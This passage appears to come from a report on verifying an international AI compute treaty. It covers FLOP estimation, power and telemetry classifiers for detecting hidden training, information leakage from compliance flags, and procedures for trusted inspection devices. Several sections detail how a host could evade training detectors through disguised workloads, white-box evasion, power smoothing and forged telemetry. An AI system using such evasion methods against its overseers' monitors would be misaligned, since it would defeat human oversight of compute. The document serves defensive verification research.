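Because the total is a product, a percentage error in one factor causes the same percentage error in the total. If the true utilization was 50%, the chips performed 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those 29 days and crossed the 10²⁶ line on day 23. At 20%, they performed half the estimate and would need 58 days to reach the line. Both values are realistic. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia found that training jobs on a group of the company's clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, while engineers consider 35–50% healthy. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the running time would therefore be uncertain about the total by a factor of 2.5.

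The word "utilization" can mislead. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that most monitoring tools use the word for the share of time a chip was doing anything at all. A chip could show 100% on that measure while achieving a fifth of its peak performance.

Even an honest host can get the number wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips whose software reported 54% of peak. The chips' hardware counters indicated about 26%. The software had assumed that part of the model was four times as wide as it really was, which inflated its FLOP count about threefold, and the corrected figure was 18%. The hardware counters give a better estimate through a simple formula:

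utilization ≈ share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

In controlled tests on H100s, this Nvidia telemetry came within two percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time, after a correction for wasted operations. Nvidia designed it to show owners how efficiently their chips run. A treaty inspector could not rely on it any more than on other chip telemetry.

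The remaining gap between 26% and 18% shows that the treaty also needs to define a FLOP. Chips pad matrices to fit fixed block sizes, so they perform more operations than the mathematics requires. The excess averages 2–3% for large, well-shaped matrices and can exceed 50% for very small ones. Number formats make a bigger difference. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and newer chips have a 4-bit format that doubles the rate again. If the treaty counts every operation equally, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training could double the recorded total without making the model larger.

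The inspector can work around the uncertainty by calculating an upper limit on a site's compute. The *TRACE artifact*, the published code of a study on what data center telemetry can detect or rule out, assigns each type of chip a deliberately generous speed, so that any error makes the limit too high rather than too low. In the example, chips running constantly at their full 16-bit peak would reach the ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days, so this method could not clear a large site for long. But 3,000 such chips could not reach the ceiling in a year, whatever they were doing, so the inspector could clear a site of that size with a chip count alone if it was not working with other sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a host determined to break a treaty could spread one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so the inspector would also have to add up the totals across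 sites.

### Using power to measure computation

To get closer than an upper limit, the sensor needs a signal that the host cannot rewrite. Power is the obvious candidate because every operation uses energy. The device would add up the energy that a machine drew, subtract the overhead that the machine would have used anyway, and divide:

operations = (total energy − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

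*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a prototype on a hobbyist-scale board. It combined power monitoring with live utilization data so that the developer's code could stay hidden. This approach is weak because the host can change the energy used per operation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on an Nvidia A100, an older data center chip. They multiplied matrices in five number formats, with six kinds of data. Multiplying 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Multiplying 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as often as possible used the most, 19.5 picojoules, or about 25 times as much. Most of the difference came from the number format. But even with the format fixed at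 16 bits, changing the data could nearly double the energy, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

A cheating host can exploit that range. It declares a job, and the inspector has to accept any energy reading that an honest version of the job could have produced. The host then runs the job on data that uses little energy and spends the savings on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues show that two things limit how much it can hide:

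- **Energy:** hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation
- **Time:** hidden operations ≤ time left over from the declared job × speed of the hidden work

A larger declared job provides more cover for hidden work but leaves less time for it, so the most work can be hidden when the declared job is of intermediate size. On the A100, the worst case came when the declared job used 42% of the machine's capacity. Running 8-bit operations at twice the speed for the other 58% of the time allowed hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full 16-bit capacity. A power meter therefore could not rule out a hidden job larger than the machine's entire declared capacity.

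This is a theoretical maximum that assumes every condition favors the cheater at once. So Kimpson and colleagues also ran real attacks, in which an honest run and a cheating run drew the same total energy. The most successful attack hid 41% of a machine's capacity.

The inspector can narrow the gap with further information or assumptions. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Largest hidden workload, as a share of the machine's capacity |
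|---|---|
| The declared job used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared job needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The improvement to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed during the original job. Without it, rerunning the job leaves the figure near 1. A power meter doesn't measure clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing it is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might eventually establish it. The last two rows also depend on guesses about what a cheater would do.

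Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and do not offer a version for whole facilities, so applying these shares to the 100,000 chips in the example is an extrapolation. If 0.41 of capacity went unnoticed, the hidden work would run at 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, slightly faster than the declared training run. Those would be 8-bit operations, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch. But even the most optimistic figure, 0.059, would allow 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 196 days. A power meter could therefore support a compute estimate, but it could not by itself enforce a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations at a large site.

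Timing puzzles are another possible source of evidence. Monfared and colleagues gave chips computational problems with a known amount of work and measured how long the answers took. Other jobs on the same chip slowed the answers, and larger language models generally slowed them more. Puzzles built from matrix multiplication responded to load on the units that do most AI work, while another type responded to load on the chip's general-purpose units. A sensor could therefore detect a busy chip without trusting its counters. However, the results do not show how to convert delay into FLOP, and running puzzles continuously used extra power and slowed the legitimate work.

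All these methods measure the total compute for a machine or a building rather than for one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using receipts to track the compute used for each model. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would record how much computation went into every intermediate result and pass the record on with the result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers from which training started, would give the total FLOP used to produce a finished set of weights. The designers would have to avoid counting shared work twice. They would also need a trusted processor beside every chip, a requirement that external sensors are meant to avoid.

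An inspector can tell from a compute total how busy the host is. For a company that sells access to its models, that roughly measures demand. Daily totals might also show when a large training run began and ended. Quarterly totals would hide most of this, but the inspector would wait up to three months to learn of a violation.

### Reporting only yes or no

A compliance flag reveals less than a chip count or compute total. If the rule limits chips or FLOP, the sensor still measures the quantity but reports only whether it is within the limit. Some flags can use simpler measurements. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the bandwidth into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the connections could carry the text that inference produces but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. A sensor could then report whether traffic stayed below the cap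 without determining what the chips were computing.

Checking compliance with a rule against training may require a classifier, and the compliance flag would be only as accurate as that classifier. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) fitted one to more than 1,400 labeled recordings.

Even a simple limit produces errors when the measurement is imprecise. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the sensor's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 10%. A compliant host that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would trigger a false alarm about 13% of the time, and a violator that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ would escape detection about 18% of the time. Negotiators could reduce false alarms by setting the alarm threshold at 1.2 × 10²⁶. The compliant host would then trigger it less than once in a thousand reports, but the violator would escape detection about 82% of the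 time. Negotiators would have to decide how large a violation they could tolerate and set the legal limit low enough to allow for it.

An inspector who receives only a "compliant" flag also cannot tell how close the host is to the limit. An estimate of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP might lead the inspector to ask for a closer look.

### What repeated answers reveal

The inspector can learn much more than one bit by asking again with a different threshold. Suppose a host has 37,200 chips and wants to reveal only whether it is within a limit. The inspector starts with a range of 0 to 100,000 and asks whether the host has more than 50,000 chips (no), more than 25,000 (yes), and more than 37,500 (no). Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers it is 100,000 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 98 chips wide. Seven more answers would give the exact number, so seventeen harmless-looking flags can reveal as much as a full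 count.

The most direct remedy is to fix the threshold in the treaty and build it into the device. The designers of AVNG did this with their 2 kg plutonium threshold, so inspectors could not narrow down a sample's mass by repeating the test with different thresholds. But as training methods improve, the parties may want to lower a compute ceiling, and testing against each new ceiling can reveal more about the host's compute total. The host can protect itself by requiring joint approval of every change and by allowing only a few.

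Fixing the threshold does not fully close the leak if the measurement is noisy. If a sensor has a random error of 2% and takes a fresh measurement for every query, it will sometimes wrongly answer "over" for a host just below the limit. The frequency of those errors shows how close the host is. An "over" rate of 16% would put it about 2% below the limit. The device should therefore decide once per reporting period and repeat the stored answer for later queries.

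Rounding works better for counts and totals. A count rounded to the nearest 1,000 has 101 possible values between 0 and 100,000, which is less than 7 bits of information, and repeating the question reveals nothing more while the count stays the same. But a host could cheat by adding several hundred chips without changing the reported figure. Rounding can also fail to hide the exact number if the inspector may choose which machines or dates a report covers, because the inspector could add a few machines at a time and see when the rounded figure changes. The treaty should therefore also fix the groups of machines and the reporting periods.

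Finally, the treaty can limit the number of queries. One flag a month can leak at most 12 bits a year through its content, too few to determine an exact chip count even if the inspector could choose the threshold. The limit should also cover failed reports since, as Cankaya notes, someone who deliberately triggers faults can leak one bit with each. With a monthly limit, however, the 100,000 chips in the example could complete a forbidden training run between reports.

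These remedies can be combined. A sensor could issue one flag a month for the whole site, using a threshold that only the two governments acting together could change. An inspector who needed more detail after an alarm would have to use a separate procedure rather than send the sensor more queries.

### Whether coarse totals are enough

Cankaya has a more basic objection to aggregate measurements. The working paper lists rules that the United States and China might plausibly want. Developers would have to keep their models' written reasoning understandable to human supervisors, report each system during and after training, and deploy only approved models. Nobody could use the models for listed purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A total of training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would be little evidence of compliance with any of these rules. The same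 chips could use the same amount of energy to run an approved model or a forbidden one.

Cankaya wants a monitoring system to capture evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass, so that inspectors can later check a random sample. The hardest violation to catch would be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and Cankaya argues that a system able to detect this could also detect unapproved models and covert training. Cankaya objects to coarse measurements but accepts short verdicts. In the proposed design, the detailed evidence stays in the host's building, and the inspector normally learns only which records passed the check.

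The best reply is that a treaty might not contain such rules. If it limits only total computation or the size of training runs, the inspector doesn't need to know which model answered which customer. A coarser system would also collect less information that could leak, and it could be simpler to build and inspect. Cankaya seems aware of the drawbacks of the more ambitious approach and asks readers whether it is "trying too much".

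The reply is convincing for a cap on chips or on a site's total computation, and for sites too small to reach a training ceiling. It is weaker for a training ceiling at a large site that mainly serves customers. At 40% utilization, the 100,000 chips in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than twelve times the training ceiling. The inspector would have to establish that all but about 8% of that work was inference or other permitted activity, which is impossible from even an accurate total. The treaty would need either a reliable way to recognize training or a way to check the host's records of what it ran. Governments could avoid the problem by capping all computation, which would be easier to verify but would restrict the use of existing models as much as the development of new ones.

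## Detecting hidden training from power and telemetry

A sensor can tell training from inference only because training adds a backward pass and an optimizer update to the forward pass that both perform. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, argues that a host can move the energy use from this extra computation around, or reduce it by training less, but cannot train without it.

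A power meter doesn't show how much text a chip has processed. A chip that draws 600 watts might be training on a few documents or running inference on many more. Rahman and Tajdari looked for other jobs that do about as much arithmetic as training for each byte fetched from memory. They tried 286 deliberately difficult configurations on an H100, and 101 fell within the training range. The closest matches included language models in the "prefill" stage, when the model reads the user's whole prompt at once. In the later "decode" stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time and spends more time waiting for memory.

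Changes in power from moment to moment are more informative. During the optimizer update, the chip probably mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it draws less current than in the other phases. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this brief dip in power distinguishes training better than any other feature of the signal. Power draw also rises and falls regularly during large training runs, because thousands of chips compute nearly in step, pause to exchange results, and start again. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly at each pause.

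### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, published in June 2026, used only telemetry. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

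Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, and the trees' combined votes decide the answer. The tests use 166 statistics for each 30-second window, including averages, variability and repeating patterns. On runs they had not used to fit it, the forest labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of the windows with AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When it was fitted to eight of the nine chip models and tested on the one left out, it was more than 99% accurate every time.

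The disguised runs came from five rounds in which Rahman and Tajdari played both host and inspector. As hosts, they disguised training by changing how hard the chip worked, reducing its memory use, imitating other programs, mixing training with inference, or spreading it over several chips. As inspectors, they refitted the classifier with examples of the new disguises. A classifier fitted only to ordinary workloads did badly and missed one strategy completely, but once it had examples of a strategy, it caught that strategy every time.

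A real inspector would also face strategies that nobody had thought to include. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family of strategies at a time and measured how often the classifier caught it. The average was 95.2% across 18 families. Two more families used white-box evasion, in which the host knows how the classifier works, and including them lowered the average to 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp later quoted this average as 98.2%, which is actually the accuracy on the full collection of runs.)

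White-box evasion, which is designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, cut detection to as little as 6%. After refitting with other white-box examples, the classifier caught 87% of disguised full training but only 43% of disguised low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computation because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A host that inspected the classifier before letting it into a data center would gain the same knowledge.

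The averages make the classifier look safer than it is because they count every family equally, but a host would pick the strategy that worked best. Even a host without inside knowledge could escape detection about 41% of the time with one strategy that kept the chip's utilization low. The classifier did better on machines with up to eight chips, catching at least 99.6% of training that used any of four multi-chip disguises. These results are probably more relevant to a treaty than the single-chip failures, because frontier training needs many chips.

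### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around an H200's power cable. It measures only current, but far more often than telemetry does. Their results, published in September 2026, start with 930 ordinary five-second recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each recorded ten times during inference and thirty times during training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier, also a random forest, first decides whether the chip is doing AI work and then whether that work is training. It was 97% accurate on models they had not used to fit it.

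Another 680 recordings covered four ways of disguising training: splitting up the optimizer update, throttling the chip, mixing full training with inference, and mixing LoRA with inference. When fitted to three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training, except for the LoRA mixture, where it caught between 48% and 88%. The optimizer update took up only about 1% of each recording, so it barely affected statistics calculated over the full five seconds.

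Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches the recording for a single short, deep dip with the right mix of frequencies. Detection of the LoRA mixture rose to at least 98%. The rule raised no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but they had set its threshold to ensure that. It did raise some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold.

The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326. Scher and Thiergart had warned that hosts might fool this kind of classifier with little loss of performance, and these results suggest that doing so is harder than they feared. But Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four strategies, and a government with enough spare chips might accept a threefold slowdown.

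The disguise that best evaded both classifiers used LoRA, which adapts an existing model and is a poor way to build a new one. The disguise is therefore of limited use to a host that secretly wants a new frontier model. It would be a bigger problem for a treaty that also restricted changes to existing models.

### Telemetry compared with a probe

| | Telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | External probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
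|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings, once a second | One reading, ten million times a second |
| Main test | 30-second windows on nine chip models | 5-second recordings on one chip |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Hardest strategy, if missing from the examples | 43% caught | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Can the host forge it? | Yes, on current chips | Not without reaching the probe |
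| What the inspector needs | Protected counters and software | Physical access, and a guarded probe for each chip |

The detection rates for the hardest strategy are not directly comparable, because the host knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked in the telemetry experiment but not in the probe experiment. The probe might do worse against an equally well-informed host.

Telemetry costs almost nothing to collect, but Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the host cannot forge the readings. To prevent forgery, they say the chip would need a protected route for reading the counters and would have to sign the data so that nobody could substitute an old recording. The inspector would also need proof that the monitoring software was the agreed version. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied how much computation a power meter could miss, point out that such protected read-outs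 and firmware do not exist yet.

Telemetry can miss changes in power use even when no one has tampered with it. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang and Adámek (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia chips and found that the built-in sensors of the A100 and H100 measure power during only 25% of the running time. During the other 75%, a chip can draw a very different amount of power without affecting the reading.

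Telemetry from the AI chip also does not cover the rest of the machine. Rahman and Tajdari measured one desktop computer's power at the wall with a plug-in meter. Some of their disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work hard, which raised the power used outside the AI chip to 180–230 watts, compared with the usual 68–80 watts for undisguised AI and scientific work. The AI chip's own readings did not show this extra load.

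If the inspector uses an external probe, the host can change the signal only by changing what the chip does. But the inspector needs physical access to install the probe and a way to protect it for years afterwards. Monitoring every chip at the example site from the previous section would take 100,000 probes.

An inspector could also use both the power probe and the host's telemetry. A host that forged its telemetry would then have to keep the forged power readings consistent with the probe's, second by second, while hiding its real workload.

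### How many false alarms to expect

A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so the telemetry classifier would produce:

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88 false flags per chip per day

For 100,000 chips, that is an average of 8.8 million false flags a day, even if one false flag makes another more likely. Such dependence affects how the flags are distributed, and therefore whether an inspector can filter them out.

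The calculation assumes that a real data center runs a mixture of work similar to the one in the experiment. Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs, which is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 3.06% unless they scored whole runs rather than windows. A site that ran only familiar workloads might therefore produce far fewer than 88 flags per chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could also do much worse. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, refitted it to their published data and applied it to new recordings from an H200. The version fitted with examples of disguised training flagged every window of prefill as training, but no windows of decode. It would have raised constant false alarms at a site with servers dedicated to prefill.

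The version without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prefill windows, but it completely missed one of three runs that hid training alongside inference. Some of the difference may come from the equipment, since Kimpson used a slower digitizer and reached only 91% accuracy on the original data. Still, an inspector could not have predicted either failure from the original accuracy figures.

### Combining evidence over time and across chips

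An inspector can reduce false alarms by requiring repeated flags. Suppose the sensor counts flags for a day and reports a chip only if the total exceeds 150. If errors were independent, a chip doing permitted work would average 88 flags with a standard deviation of about 9, so it would almost never reach 150. A chip that trained openly all day would collect about 2,850. A host could stay below the threshold by training for only about half an hour a day. At that rate, the 100,000 chips would need around three and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

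In practice, the errors are not independent, because the same program on the same chip tends to produce similar readings hour after hour. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest this. When they lengthened the window from 5 to 30 seconds, accuracy rose only from 98.15% to 98.21%. If the errors were independent, six times as much data should have removed most of them.

In the extreme case, 3.06% of permitted workloads would trigger the classifier in every window and the rest never would. The average would still be 88 flags per chip, but about 3,060 of the 100,000 chips would appear to be training all day, and longer monitoring would not clear them. Missed detections can cluster in the same way. The 43% detection rate for disguised LoRA is an average over three variants, and a host might find a variant that the classifier misses nearly every time.

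Adding up evidence across chips works well if their errors are independent. In a group of 1,000 chips, independent errors would flag about 31 in a typical window and almost never as many as 100, whereas a training run that used the whole group would flag nearly all of them. But a popular chatbot might run the same software on all 1,000 chips, and if that work resembled training, it could set off every sensor together. The inspector would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on each site's permitted work instead of relying on a laboratory figure.

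Kimpson tested a simple version of this idea. The monitor examined a five-second window of current every second and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work and detected all 188 periods of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The median detection delay was three seconds.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is about 2.7 per chip per day. That is far below 88, but across 100,000 chips it would still mean about 270,000 a day. The chip was also idle for most of the 8.8 hours and served a model for only 29 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but with so little data, the true rate while serving could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

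### Looking for undeclared work instead of training

Kimpson's monitor instead learned only from recordings of work that the host had declared (prefill, decode and idling) and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of training or evasion. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows of hidden training across five types of disguise. Those five did not include the LoRA mixture, and none was designed specifically to defeat this monitor.

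An alarm from such a monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that carried out every step of training but threw away the updates, so no model was trained. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a violation.

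The method is a template check like the one in TRIS, and it shares the weakness that the host's own machines supply the template. Inspectors will usually notice if they forget to record a permitted activity, because the monitor will raise constant alarms whenever that activity occurs. But if the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and raise no alarm, so the absence of alarms does not show that the monitor works.

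Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the monitor with known training that closely resembles what a host might hide. A compromised monitor could catch obvious training but miss a better-hidden run. The inspectors would also have to record on several days, because a reference based on a single session flagged 29% of ordinary decode windows from other days.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes the reverse approach, a detector fitted only to telemetry from Llama training. Training Qwen models, a different family, produced similar telemetry. Inference and image classifier training were clearly different, while training BERT, an older kind of language model, fell close to the boundary. The study covered a single chip, and a host could defeat the method by making its training look unusual. The approach is therefore better suited to confirming that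 declared training took place than to finding hidden training.

### One meter for the whole building

Installing a probe on every chip would be a large project, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on a facility's power supply. Their detector looks for a cycle of computing and pausing that repeats about once a second. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the detector tracks it. Two meter readings a second are enough if each one averages the power over half a second or less.

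Against undisguised training, the simulated detector caught at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an inspector would see about three false alarms a day for the entire building. To reduce them further, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive five-minute windows. They first calculated a p-value for each window, which is the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training. They then converted it into a score:

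score = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window with a p-value of 0.01 scores 5, and one with a p-value of 0.5 scores about 0.7. The detector multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, so five windows in a row at 0.01 would be enough. When there is no training, the scores average 1. If the windows are independent, this limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000, however long the sensor runs. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the detector raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

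The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. However, in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so longer monitoring would not have helped. The disguise did not slow the chips, but it made learning less efficient. In a small-scale experiment, the host needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

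The rhythm is also not unique to training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three decision rules on five simulated loads that trained no model, and every rule flagged each load at least 97% of the time. One load was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and another was an oscillation caused by a chip's own power controls. A compliant host could produce either by accident.

Data center owners may want to remove the rhythm anyway, because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps chips busy with dummy calculations during the pauses. The software eliminated the pulses on a large training cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%. The *EasyRider* power supply spreads sudden power changes over thirty seconds or more. A host could install either one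 for legitimate reasons and, as a side effect, hide the rhythm from a building-level meter, with far less slowdown than the 28–69% in the single-chip tests.

If a power supply smooths the power draw, the inspector could move the meter to the chips' side of the supply. This would not help against software that adds dummy calculations, because they change the power draw of the chips themselves. A fast probe might still distinguish the optimizer update from the dummy calculations, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

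### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. Developers use this method to teach models to reason. The model generates many answers to a problem, which is inference, and receives a score for each one. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating the answers took from about 70% to more than 90% of the time. In the paper's own smaller test, it took 49–58%.

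The generating stage of reinforcement learning uses the same software as ordinary inference. If a host puts it on separate chips, those chips never perform a backward pass, and a classifier would correctly label their work as inference even though it is part of a training run. The treaty would have to state whether this work counts toward a training ceiling. If it does, the inspector would need evidence connecting the generating chips to those that update the weights. Network traffic might provide it, because the host has to send new weights to the generating chips repeatedly. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp report a test of reinforcement learning, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge.

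### From eight chips to thousands

All the measured detection results come from systems far smaller than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and the largest models they trained had 70 billion weights.

Larger training runs could be easier to detect because their chips work in sync for long periods and communicate heavily. The near-perfect results on eight-chip machines are consistent with this. But none of these experiments reproduced the conditions of a commercial data center, which runs many jobs at once and serves many users with unpredictable demands.

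The building-level simulation includes a mixture of jobs. Its model of training power uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, because a false alarm occurs when the detector classifies inference as training. The team plans to measure real multi-chip training with an external meter but does not yet have the hardware.

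## Getting both sides to trust the processor and its code

A detector is useful to a treaty only if both governments believe that the device in the data center runs it faithfully and does nothing else. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, worked out how two states might reach that belief about an instrument for inspecting warheads in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012). They considered it fairly easy to satisfy either side alone. Satisfying both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, since the other could tamper with it if it went last.

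The host normally handles the device last, because the device works in the host's building and measures its secrets. The host may also refuse to give the device back. The Los Alamos procedure is meant to give the inspector confidence in the device despite these constraints, and most of it would apply to an AI sensor.

### From joint design to retirement

The two sides start by designing the device together, and each keeps reference copies. MacArthur and colleagues found that almost the same design rules serve certification (the host's check for leaks) and authentication (the inspector's check for false answers). The device should have few functions, simple connections between its parts and complete documentation. Neither side may add a part that the other does not fully understand. In *Trusted Processor*, a Russian-American presentation on the same problem, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues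 (2007) asked for circuit boards with only two layers, because inspectors can follow every wire on such a board without X-rays.

Keeping the device's functions to a minimum is a simple remedy because it leaves fewer places to hide something. But it makes the device harder to adapt when the treaty changes, and it does not protect against a harmful design choice that looks innocent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened it on purpose. The algorithm was public, but outsiders could not tell how its designers had chosen its constants. Aarne and Petrie want each side to justify every design choice to the other, so that a choice without a good reason would stand out.

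For the next step, fabrication, Aarne and Petrie propose locking the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design and stationing observers from each bloc in the factory. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen test sites that the manufacturer does not run. This helps both sides, but the factory's owner has to let a rival watch its production methods.

The host then certifies several finished copies, and the inspector randomly picks one to put into service and one or more to take home and dismantle. The rest become spares under a joint seal. The host can accept this because none of the copies has measured anything yet, so dismantling one reveals no secrets.

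The two sides' needs conflict again when the code is loaded. The inspector wants to read the code from the exact unit that will be used, while the host does not want foreign equipment plugged into a device it has already certified. Storing the code on a memory chip that either side can remove and read in a separate machine would help. Asking the device for a fingerprint of its own code is less convincing, because altered hardware could return the right fingerprint while running different code.

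After that, the inspector depends on seals and on custody, meaning an unbroken record of who has had access to the device. As vulnerability testers at Argonne National Laboratory, Johnston and Warner studied many hundreds of seals. They conclude in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that typical seals have serious design flaws and are easy to spoof. They also think that making a host-controlled information barrier believable to inspectors "may not be solvable", but they offer this as an opinion and describe no tests of an information barrier, so it carries less weight than their experience with seals. A sensor's seals would have to hold for years in the host's own building. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards would watch the equipment continuously.

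While the device is in service, the inspector needs to test it without the host knowing which test is under way. MacArthur and colleagues found this hard to arrange for warheads, because the test objects would be kilograms of plutonium in the host's facility. They suggested, among other options, a generator that imitates the detector's signals. An inspector could use one to feed recorded power signals into an AI sensor at unannounced times, which would test everything except the probe. The host would then also have to certify the generator.

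When the device is finally retired, the inspector may want to examine it before trusting its results. The Los Alamos design rules try to allow this by requiring the device to hold no secrets when switched off. A sensor that adds up computation over a year cannot fully obey that rule, because its running total has to survive a power failure. The host could destroy the memory and hand over the rest, but it would need to be sure that no other part had stored anything. If the host refuses, the inspector never examines the unit that produced the verdicts and has to judge it by examining copies.

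MacArthur and colleagues consider only the case where both governments want the agreement to succeed. They also expect reciprocity to discourage abuse, because the two governments take turns as host and inspector. An AI treaty would have to work even if a government signed it while planning to cheat, so its procedure could not rely as much on goodwill.

### What random selection can catch

Dismantling a random sample works well against a host that has to alter many devices. If inspectors examine a fixed share of the devices, then:

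chance of finding at least one altered device = 1 − (1 − share examined)^(number altered)

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in 1,000. At that rate, a host that altered 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of getting caught. At a site with 100,000 AI chips and a probe on each, a host would have to alter 5,000 probes to hide training on 5,000 chips. An inspector who dismantled about 100 probes would then have a 99% chance of finding an altered one.

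If a single meter covers the whole building, the two sides need to trust only one device. Suppose they make ten copies, and the inspector puts one into service and dismantles four. The host's best strategy for cheating is to alter two of the ten. It then has an 11% chance that one altered copy goes into service and the other is not dismantled, and a 67% chance that the inspector finds an altered copy. Few governments would want to take that risk if being caught meant the end of the treaty.

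The host gets much less protection from sampling. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. If the inspector's side planted one leaking sensor among 100,000, examining one in every 1,000 sensors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The host therefore has to rely mainly on controlling what physically leaves the building.

All these figures assume that the laboratory recognizes every altered device it examines. If it recognized only one in ten, the 99% would fall to 39%. Sampling also finds nothing if the flaw is in the agreed design, because every copy matches it. Nor can it catch a host that swaps the device after the selection. MacArthur and colleagues admit that, although people often invoke random selection, its "operational practicalities are not well understood".

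### Hidden switches in the hardware

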